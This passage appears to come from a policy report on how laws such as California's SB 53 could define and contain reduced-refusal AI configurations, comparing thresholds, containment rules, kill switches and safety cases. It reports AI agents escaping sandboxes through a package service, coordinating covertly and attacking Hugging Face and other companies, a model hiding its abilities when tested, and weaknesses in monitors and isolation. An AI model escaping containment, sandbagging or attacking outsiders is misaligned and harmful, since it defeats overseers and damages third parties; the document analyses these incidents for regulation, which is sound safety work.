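In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement SB 53. It describes the law as a critical first step that relies on companies to manage their own risks while government bodies check their claims. The remaining work it lists includes ensuring that companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. It also says that officials' early choice of how to sort incoming incident information will shape California's approach for years.

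The report's contributors have close ties to the state and the industry. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose recommendations SB 53 put into law, and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These ties give the report useful expertise but make its assessment of the law's basic approach less independent.

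OpenAI asked for its amendments in the last days of the California legislature's session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could pass them in time. On September 3, Wiener and other lawmakers, including Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, called on frontier companies to slow development. Newsom's office responded to criticism of the SB 1047 veto by pointing out that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

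The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend whether to update them. The review does not have to consider the definition that kept the July intrusion outside the reporting duty, that of a critical safety incident.

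## Deciding which configurations and which holders a rule should cover

The state laws apply to developers based on computing power and revenue, and don't distinguish between a model with its classifiers on and the same model with them off. A rule for reduced-refusal configurations has to make that distinction. It could apply based on which safeguards a developer has removed, what the model can do, what it can access or who developed it. Lawmakers also have to decide who must comply when a customer, contractor or government tester runs the model.

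### Safeguards removed

The most direct definition covers any configuration that refuses fewer dangerous requests than the release configuration. The developer can measure the difference by comparing settings or by sending both versions the same requests. An authority would have to inspect the developer's records, because only the developer has both versions.

If a rule covered only models run with fewer safeguards than their public versions, a company could avoid it by weakening its public product. Suppose two companies run the same hacking test without classifiers, but only the first uses classifiers in its public product. The rule would cover only the first company's test, although both tests are equally dangerous. It would also cover harmless changes, such as switching off a filter on a model too weak to hack anything.

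### The baseline problem

OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that caused most of the damage in July, so there was no release configuration to compare it with. A commercial model can also lack this baseline. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those two days the comparison would have been with a product not yet generally on sale.

One solution is to compare the prototype with a similar model that is already public. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments, Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring developers to publish a system card when they publicly release a model with "materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier one of comparable or greater capability. The proposal concerns general release, but lawmakers could use the same comparison for internal models. It would have worked for OpenAI's prototype, which was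 similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not work for a prototype stronger than anything the company had released, which is likely to be the most dangerous kind.

Another repair, which needs no comparison, would be for an authority to keep a fixed set of dangerous requests and set a maximum compliance rate, such as 10%. Any configuration that complied more often would count as reduced-refusal.

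According to OpenAI's Daybreak figures, GPT-5.6-Cyber would far exceed such a limit, but GPT-5.6 Sol would stay within it even with its system-level filters removed. The limit would therefore not have covered Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, unless OpenAI had also reduced Sol's refusals in some other way.

The score also depends on how testers prompt the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance would be about 41% on a test made of OpenAI's jailbreak prompts. A model may also attack more readily when its prompt describes the targets as simulated, so testers would have to use the instructions that the developer gives the model.

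A small test set would give unreliable results near the limit. If a model's true compliance rate is 10% and the set contains 200 independent requests, 95% of scores will fall within about

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.042,

or roughly 4 percentage points, of the true rate. With 2,000 requests, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points. The authority would also have to keep the requests secret and replace them regularly, or a developer could train its model to refuse those requests and little else.

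A checklist would cover the case that the compliance limit misses. The rule would list standard protections, such as refusal training, classifiers and a monitor that can block actions, and cover any configuration that lacks at least one of them. It would have covered both models in the July attack. A company could satisfy the checklist with a classifier that blocks almost nothing, but running the request set would help expose that. Together, the checklist and the compliance limit largely solve the baseline problem, though they still cover weak models that pose little danger.

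### Measured capability

A rule could exclude weak models by covering only those that score above a threshold on tests of dangerous skills. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, takes this approach to hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

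A secret benchmark is hard to train for, but it leaves developers unsure what the rule covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and gives developers limited ability to challenge a decision. The White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

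In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a compromise based on export controls. The government has long published thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A public threshold for AI could let developers know which models need review while the detailed tests stay secret.

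Refusals make a model score below its actual capability, so testers have to remove them before measuring it. A developer may therefore have to run a reduced-refusal configuration to find out whether the rule covers that configuration. Lawmakers could address this by presuming that a large developer's untested model is dangerous until tests show otherwise.

Without that presumption, a developer could stay outside the rule by not testing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that triggers based on dangerous properties would discourage companies from investigating those properties. It adds that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A model may also hide what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra did when testers pushed it to underperform.

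The threshold can be fixed or relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative one, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A relative threshold keeps up with progress, but a model can fall below it when rivals improve, even if it remains just as good at hacking. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper models. A fixed threshold would still cover those models, though it would cover a growing share of the market over time.

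*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats the boundary of frontier AI as dependent on tools, permissions and operating environments. Testers should therefore measure a model's capability with the harness and reasoning budget the developer plans to use. Even then, a rule based only on capability would cover every chatbot built on a strong model, including those with all their safeguards on.

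### What the model can reach

A definition based on reach would cover a configuration that can act on important outside systems. The developer's engineers would list the configuration's tools, network connections and credentials, and an inspector could check the list against the actual settings. Kwon and Casper propose access to sensitive infrastructure as one possible trigger, alongside reduced safeguards and work that the company relies on. These triggers track risk well, in their view, but they depend on self-reporting that regulators can't easily verify.

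A definition based only on a list of permissions would miss indirect routes, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents used to get online in July. A useful definition would include these routes, as well as those that run through other AI systems. Kwon and Casper note that when internal systems call on one another and change shared code, it is hard even to tell where one system ends and another begins.

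A rule based only on a model's reach would also cover far too much. A weak model that sorts a company's email may hold valuable credentials, and many businesses give ordinary coding assistants access to the internet.

### Computing thresholds

A developer can estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, before training starts. But switching off a classifier doesn't change that number, so a training-compute threshold can't distinguish a model's reduced-refusal configuration from its release configuration.

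Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Models like it improve when they reason for longer, which adds to the compute used to run them but not to the training total. That total is open to dispute, because lawmakers must decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. A company could exploit this uncertainty to stay just below a compute threshold.

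The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The U.S. House text lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall outside the Act if developers learn to train them with less computing power. Anthropic's framework sets its threshold at 10²⁵ and suggests that capability may eventually be a better test.

A rule could instead limit inference compute, the operations used in running a model. Kwon and Casper think a cumulative limit would be harder to game and would restrict how long a system could run before its developer had to comply. They concede that it may not track risk. A harmless coding assistant can use more compute in a year than a hacking test uses in a week, and the agents in July reached the internet the day after testing resumed. A company might also restart the count by making a slightly different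 version of the model, unless the rule added up the compute used by all versions.

### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should start from the company. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. An accountant can check that figure, and it changes more slowly than AI technology. The rule would apply to the company's risky activities as a whole, so nobody would have to find a baseline for a prototype. It could also cover the effects of many small models working together, which a per-model threshold would miss.

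Some recent proposals combine the size of the company with the size of its models:

| Proposal | Model threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ training operations | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
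| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has tools for this, such as banking regulation's tests of common control, and that few companies are large enough to try. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's affiliates toward the developer's totals. The authority would still have to know which companies qualify. New York's law helps by requiring large developers to register, but as Kwon and Casper point out, registration doesn't show which systems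 those developers run internally.

The more serious weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. The companies that build those models and the customers who run them may spend far less than $1 billion.

Defining coverage by developer also doesn't settle when a duty should begin. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosures, plus an extra one before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. This avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, but the company still has to recognise when it is making a major decision. OpenAI might not have recognised one on July 7, when its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the agents' message board.

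To limit the burden, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes that companies focus their reports on their most capable or riskiest internal model, and write a new report when they start using a substantially more capable or riskier one. Even a rule based on the company therefore needs a way to identify risky configurations.

### Four constructed cases

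The following invented cases show how the definitions differ. The large company spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An attempt at a dangerous request counts as compliance, whether or not it succeeds.

| | Hacking test with classifiers off | Unreleased research prototype | Internal coding agent | Small academic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Large company | Large company | Large company | University |
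| Safeguards | Trained refusals only | None | All those of the release configuration | None (helpful-only) |
| Compliance with dangerous requests | 2% | 70% | 2% | 95% |
| Hacking tasks solved with refusals removed | 60% | 65% | 60% | 5% |
| Reach | Package service linked to the internet | Package service linked to the internet | Internet, company code and credentials | None |
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²² |
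| Running operations so far | 6 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

Applying each definition gives these results:

| Definition | Hacking test | Prototype | Coding agent | Academic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer safeguards than the release configuration | Yes | No baseline | No | No baseline |
| More than 10% compliance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lacks a protection on the checklist | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
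| Solves more than 50% of hacking tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wide reach | Only if indirect routes count | Only if indirect routes count | Yes | No |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| More than 10²⁵ running operations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Developer spends more than $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Combined test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The combined test covers highly capable configurations that have weak safeguards or wide reach. A configuration has weak safeguards if it fails the checklist or exceeds the compliance limit. Wide reach includes indirect routes.

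The academic model refuses almost nothing, but it can do little damage, so a rule that covered it would burden research for little benefit. A rule should cover the coding agent, even though it refuses at normal rates, because agents at OpenAI crossed boundaries in ordinary training tasks and this one already has company credentials.

The capability and developer definitions give the same answers as the combined test in these four cases. Unlike the combined test, however, both simpler definitions would also cover a public chatbot that the same company runs with full safeguards and no tools.

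### Limits of the combined test

When a rule requires several conditions at once, a company can avoid it by concluding that one is missing. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a high cyber risk rating. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework required extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy. The combined test reduces this problem because either weak safeguards or wide reach is enough, but a company could still underestimate capability. The presumption about untested models would help only until the company produced a low score.

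The combined test would also miss a group of weaker agents that are dangerous only together, unless testers measured the group as a whole. It would miss a capable model with full safeguards and a narrow sandbox until the model found a way out that nobody had known about.

But it would also cover many coding products that businesses use every day, since these often combine a strong model with broad access. Lawmakers could exclude a release configuration that the developer has already assessed under the release rules. This exclusion needs a baseline only when a released product exists, so a prototype could not qualify for it.

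### Customers, contractors and government testers

Most of these thresholds apply to developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that capability thresholds of this kind do little to specify who else may obtain a dangerous capability. In 2026, Irregular ran the environment in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies, and AISI ran its own tests. Neither had trained the models, so a law that applied only to developers would not have required either to contain the agents.

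The fairest approach is to assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant part of the configuration. The developer chooses which weights and safeguards to hand over and knows most about how the model has behaved, so it should disclose any dangerous tendencies and check that the recipient can run the model safely. The organisation that runs the model usually controls its network, credentials and instructions, so that organisation should be responsible for containing the model.

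A shared duty can fail if each side assumes the other has acted. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the test had internet access. The rule should therefore make the party that controls the network responsible for isolating the test, and require the developer to confirm the isolation before testing begins.

Anthropic's framework already partly covers other holders. It would require independent evaluators, and third parties with access they could misuse, to maintain security that matches the sensitivity of that access. Its examples of such access include access to versions with reduced safeguards. The duty would apply to contractors of any size. But the framework's security provisions mainly address theft and insider threats, and they don't mention attacks by the model on outsiders.

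Vetted customers' duties should vary with what they do. A security company that uses a chat window to analyse attack logs poses little risk to others. If the company runs autonomous agents with network access, it should have the same duty to contain them as the developer has, even if it spends far less than $1 billion a year. Heavy duties for every customer would discourage small defenders from applying for access, and Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders may need a capable model at short notice.

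The developer could enforce these conditions by withdrawing access, but that would give it more power over its customers. Axios describes trusted access as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Setting the main conditions in law would limit that power and give customers the same terms from every developer.

Government testers are harder to cover. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and an American state would struggle to enforce a rule against a British agency such as AISI. A developer could make safe testing a condition of access, but it would then be setting terms for the body that is supposed to check its work. A better solution is for governments to bind their own testers to the standards they impose on companies.

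Governments can also restrict who uses a model, as the United States did with its June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic also withdrew the models from users the controls didn't cover, and the government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Such controls can take effect quickly, but in this case customers who were using the models safely also lost access.

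### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, without the developer's knowledge. The released safeguards therefore protect the public only from users who choose to keep them. Before releasing such a model, the developer should measure what it can do with its refusals removed. If the result is too dangerous, the developer can still withhold the weights, but no rule can reliably get them back once people have downloaded them.

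Most American rules have little practical reach over developers in China, where many leading open-weight models are made. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, restricting access to a closed model's reduced-refusal configuration may delay determined attackers only by months.

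There is still a case for regulating tests like OpenAI's. The danger in July came from the developer's own agents, and securing the test would have protected Hugging Face whatever models criminals could download. The combined test could also apply to anyone who runs a capable open-weight agent with weak safeguards or wide reach, though only companies and universities, not criminals, would have reason to comply.

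Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for dangerous models that spread beyond the frontier companies. They think strict limits on possessing or using such models might become necessary, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence.

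Broad restrictions would also take tools away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. That same month, the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models, and Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed the letter days after publication, but Anthropic did not. Masnick accuses Anthropic of saying it opposes a ban while seeking to prohibit what makes these models useful. The companies also have a commercial stake in the debate, since cheap open-weight models compete with their products.

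The White House's testing programme may not help much with these models. It would examine only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

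## Containment requirements

European law regulates laboratory work on genetically modified micro-organisms separately from their release. Directive 2009/41/EC covers "contained use", meaning work done under specific measures that limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment. Directive 2001/18/EC covers deliberate release, whether in a field trial or in a product. A laboratory with no plans to sell anything still has duties under the first directive. A containment requirement for AI would similarly apply to whoever runs a covered configuration.

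OpenAI and Anthropic already use most of the protections such a duty could require, because they rebuilt their test environments after the incidents of 2026. Their measures show what the largest companies can do, but almost all the evidence on how well the measures work comes from the companies themselves.

### Isolation

The basic protection is isolated execution, which keeps any code that a model writes or runs in a sandbox, separated from the host computer and the rest of the network. OpenAI states in its technical report on the July incident that high-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. Anthropic reports in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation.

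A containment duty would have to cover indirect paths as well as direct internet access, since OpenAI's agents got out through the package service. Indirect paths include shared services, cloud connections and links to other private networks. OpenAI's plan bars high-risk work from using either kind of path and allows only a controlled cache of web content when a task needs it.

Shared services and credentials need their own controls because they connect runs that are supposed to be separate. OpenAI withdrew the agents' shared login in early July and removed the package service from its research sandboxes after the attack. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep the keys to the model's API (which software uses to send requests to the model) outside the test environment. A rule could require separate credentials for each run, valid only for that run's task.

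Independent layers of containment keep a single mistake from letting a model escape. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI now controls network access at the sandbox and across the whole computing cluster, and designs these controls so that a compromised job cannot change its own limits.

The benefit depends on the layers failing separately. Suppose that a barrier fails in one run out of 1,000 and that a test has 20,000 runs. With one barrier, the tester should expect

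20,000 × 0.001 = 20 escapes.

With two barriers that fail independently, the expected number is

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.02.

If the same misconfiguration disables both barriers, the number goes back to 20. A rule that only required a certain number of layers, regardless of what they have in common, would achieve little.

Some testers object that realistic tests need a network, which is why AISI left internet access open in July. OpenAI has since built an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages that models can browse without accessing live sites. The company considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

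When a test still needs a live connection, Anthropic works with outside testers to check whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its declared scope. A legal rule could follow the same approach by making offline testing the default and allowing exceptions for a stated reason. Each exception would require a list of permitted destinations and a monitor that blocks everything else. AISI could still have run its July test under such a rule, with somewhat less realism.

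A rule should not demand complete physical separation from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said this would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted the extra security would be worth it (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). OpenAI keeps some outside connections because its staff need them to run and monitor experiments, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The rule should instead require developers to keep the model from using those connections.

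### Monitoring and stopping a run

OpenAI's stronger isolation failed on September 20, when a model in training used a misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. Live monitoring is meant to catch such failures in time to act, since records alone may go unread. A letter from U.S. Rep. Casar's office pointed out that Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months.

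Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. The detectors pass possible problems to other automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results). For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored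 models.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system and found that it would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. However, OpenAI built the system after the attack, so it already knew what the system had to catch.

An alert helps only if someone has the authority to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new procedure, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff let the test continue after an alert.

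The September incident happened a month after OpenAI announced this procedure. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

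Later that month, OpenAI proposed that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. This would not have stopped the September run, because someone had acknowledged the alert within minutes. The law could instead require a run to stop once a short deadline passes, unless a named person has recorded why the alert is false. This would interrupt harmless research more often.

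Staff also need a reliable way to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output, so the stop works even if the researcher's own code ignores it. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that all jobs lose permission if the central system fails.

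Noticing a problem and deciding what to do takes time beyond the 35 seconds. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a run could continue for about an hour. The July agents took almost 13 hours to go from running their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to gaining administrator-level access, so an hour would probably have been fast enough then, but it might not be for a faster model. OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or figures on how many false alerts led to interventions, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

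### Protected weights

Developers can stop a model only while they control every copy. In July, the models ran on OpenAI's own machines while their agents attacked other companies, so OpenAI could stop them. If the weights had left the company, someone else could have kept the models running.

After the incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Finding every copy took longer, and on July 29 OpenAI stopped another saved version from the same model family that was still in light use. It also halted work on models derived from the prototype.

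A containment duty should include an inventory of the model's saved versions, the jobs using them and the models built from them. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a register of devices that store weights, but it would not necessarily identify derived models. OpenAI's September guidelines go further by recommending that developers be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models.

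### Tests of the sandbox before use

Anthropic asks outside testers to test a sandbox before relying on it. The model being evaluated first examines the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision. During this trial, the sandbox has no internet access and should ideally be inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

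Testers must also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the agent has no access, as the prompt in the Irregular tests wrongly did.

OpenAI uses teams of its strongest hacking models to test its containment. The models found ways out of virtual machines and ways for isolated agents to communicate. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences, though Diario TI notes that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes.

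Even a long series of successful tests leaves considerable uncertainty. If 3,000 independent escape attempts all fail, the highest escape rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is given by

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001.

An evaluation with 20,000 agents could still produce about 20 escapes at that rate. The result is even weaker evidence if the model hides its abilities during the trial. Anthropic acknowledges in the alignment assessment of its own incidents that its pre-release audits had not warned of such severe misalignment. A developer therefore cannot stop monitoring just because a sandbox, or the model in it, has passed its tests.

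These requirements would be hardest for small evaluators to meet. Anthropic could move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which a university group cannot do. A developer that already has a tested sandbox and monitoring system could supply both with the model. Cheaper tools may also help. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions that Nvidia released an open-source platform for keeping agents inside sandboxes. Evaluators who depend on a developer's environment lose some independence, so there is also a case for publicly funded facilities shared by several groups.

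### What companies promise for internal use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. At the High level, the requirement applies to deployment. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, so the development requirement did not cover it in July. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

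OpenAI has made further promises since the attack. In September, it described an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before broader internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Employees can give models in internal use access to the wider internet, workplace messages and company code. For these models, OpenAI relies more on training and monitoring than on a sandbox. A containment rule for internal coding agents would have to focus on permissions and monitoring, because the agents need access to real systems to be useful.

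One goal of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself". The company's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At Google DeepMind, internal councils were to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

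METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison, found that the three policies it examined set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient, but that companies might update the policies over time.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. OpenAI explains its compliance in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", in connection with risks from getting around oversight. When it introduced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework contains internal practices beyond current legal requirements. California may therefore be unable to enforce some of OpenAI's most relevant promises.

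The companies' record of restraining themselves is mixed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, even though this hurt its competitive position. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months in 133 million conversations between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A legal duty would give companies a reason to check for such lapses even when nobody outside the company has noticed them.

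### Four legal forms

The simplest law would list required controls. A small evaluator would know exactly what to install, and an inspector could check it quickly. But a capable model may defeat the controls on any fixed list. OpenAI had several standard protections in July and more in September, and models got past them both times. A list would still catch basic failures, such as the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Requiring live monitoring and a way to stop the run would help when a barrier fails. An agency should be able to update the list, since a legislature may take years to do so.

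A performance standard would specify the required result instead, for example that no model may reach a system outside its declared environment. Developers could choose their own methods, and the standard would cover escapes that nobody had foreseen. But an authority may learn of a violation only after another company has been attacked. The calculation about escape tests shows that even thousands of trials can't prove in advance that a large evaluation will meet the standard. A performance standard is therefore more useful for deciding who is responsible after a violation than for approving a run.

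A law could also require a safety case, which is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that they can also inform decisions about internal use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines call for sandboxes that the company has tested by attacking them, live monitoring, and tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

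The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the July test, which was an evaluation. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, including evaluations.

OpenAI approves its own safety cases. A law could require developers to file the case with the authority before a run, or to wait for the authority's approval. Filing would let developers start quickly and give the authority a record to hold them to later. Requiring approval would let the authority stop a badly designed test, but it would take expert staff and might delay useful safety work. OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases can't easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, so an approval might suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

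The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's plan would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if fully implemented, but wasn't sure it would be enough. In a later proposal, OpenAI said companies should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal left open how to enforce this and what role governments should play.

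The fourth option is to license the facility, which would cover a research prototype, a commercial model and a contractor's test alike, as long as they ran in the same place. The United States licenses nuclear plants this way, and Kwon and Casper point out that government inspectors work on site at the plants. But software changes can alter an AI research environment within hours, and OpenAI warns in its incident report that security gaps can arise from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. A licence would therefore have to depend on repeated tests. Small evaluators would also need access to somebody else's licensed facility.

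### Lessons from laboratory containment

The EU's contained-use directive combines several of these forms. The laboratory assesses the risk of its work and assigns it to one of four classes. An annex lists the protections for each class, such as an airlock, which is optional in a class 3 laboratory and compulsory in class 4. The authority has more say before work begins in the higher classes.

| Class | Risk | Before work begins |
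|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority before first using the premises; later class 1 work needs no further notice |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority; start at once if it already knows the premises for this class or higher, otherwise generally wait 45 days |
| 3 | Moderate | Obtain written consent, which can take 45 days for premises already cleared for this class or higher and 90 days for others |
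| 4 | High | Same as class 3 |

American biosafety guidance also has four levels, each with its own working practices, equipment and building features. The right level depends on the procedure as well as the organism, so work that might spray infectious droplets can require more protection than other work with the same microbe. Similarly, an AI model with its safeguards off and access to a network should need stronger containment than the same weights in a chat window.

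An AI rule could adopt this graduated structure. Weak models would need only basic listed controls. To run a hacking test with a highly capable model, the developer would file a safety case and could then start at once in an environment the authority had already approved. Only the most dangerous configurations, such as those at OpenAI's Critical level without their usual safeguards, would need consent for each series of tests. Approving the environment in advance is useful because waiting 45 days before every evaluation would be impractical for companies that release new models every few months.

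The approval should lapse when containment fails. The directive requires a laboratory to review its assessment immediately if its containment measures are no longer adequate. A similar rule for AI would have made OpenAI retest its rebuilt package service before it resumed hacking tests in July. A serious escape test might have found the second flaw before the agents did.

Containing an AI model differs from containing a microbe in a laboratory because a capable model may look for flaws in its containment and find one that its developer never knew about. Protections that hold one model may fail against a stronger one, so the developer would have to test again whether each stronger model can escape.

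Biologists can also classify many organisms from long experience, whereas a new AI model has no such record. Measuring its abilities may itself be dangerous. In doubtful cases, the directive sensibly applies the stricter protections unless the laboratory can satisfy the authority that weaker ones are enough.

AI is in one respect easier to contain than microbes, because a developer can shut down an agent that is still running on the developer's machines. But shutting it down cannot undo data theft or recall malicious code that the agent has already spread, such as the package that Mythos 5 uploaded. Rules for AI should therefore put more weight on quick detection and shutdown than laboratory rules do.

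## Reporting triggers

Containment can fail without anyone outside the company finding out. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents using the package service as a message board. Hugging Face did not learn until July 20 that OpenAI's agents had attacked it.

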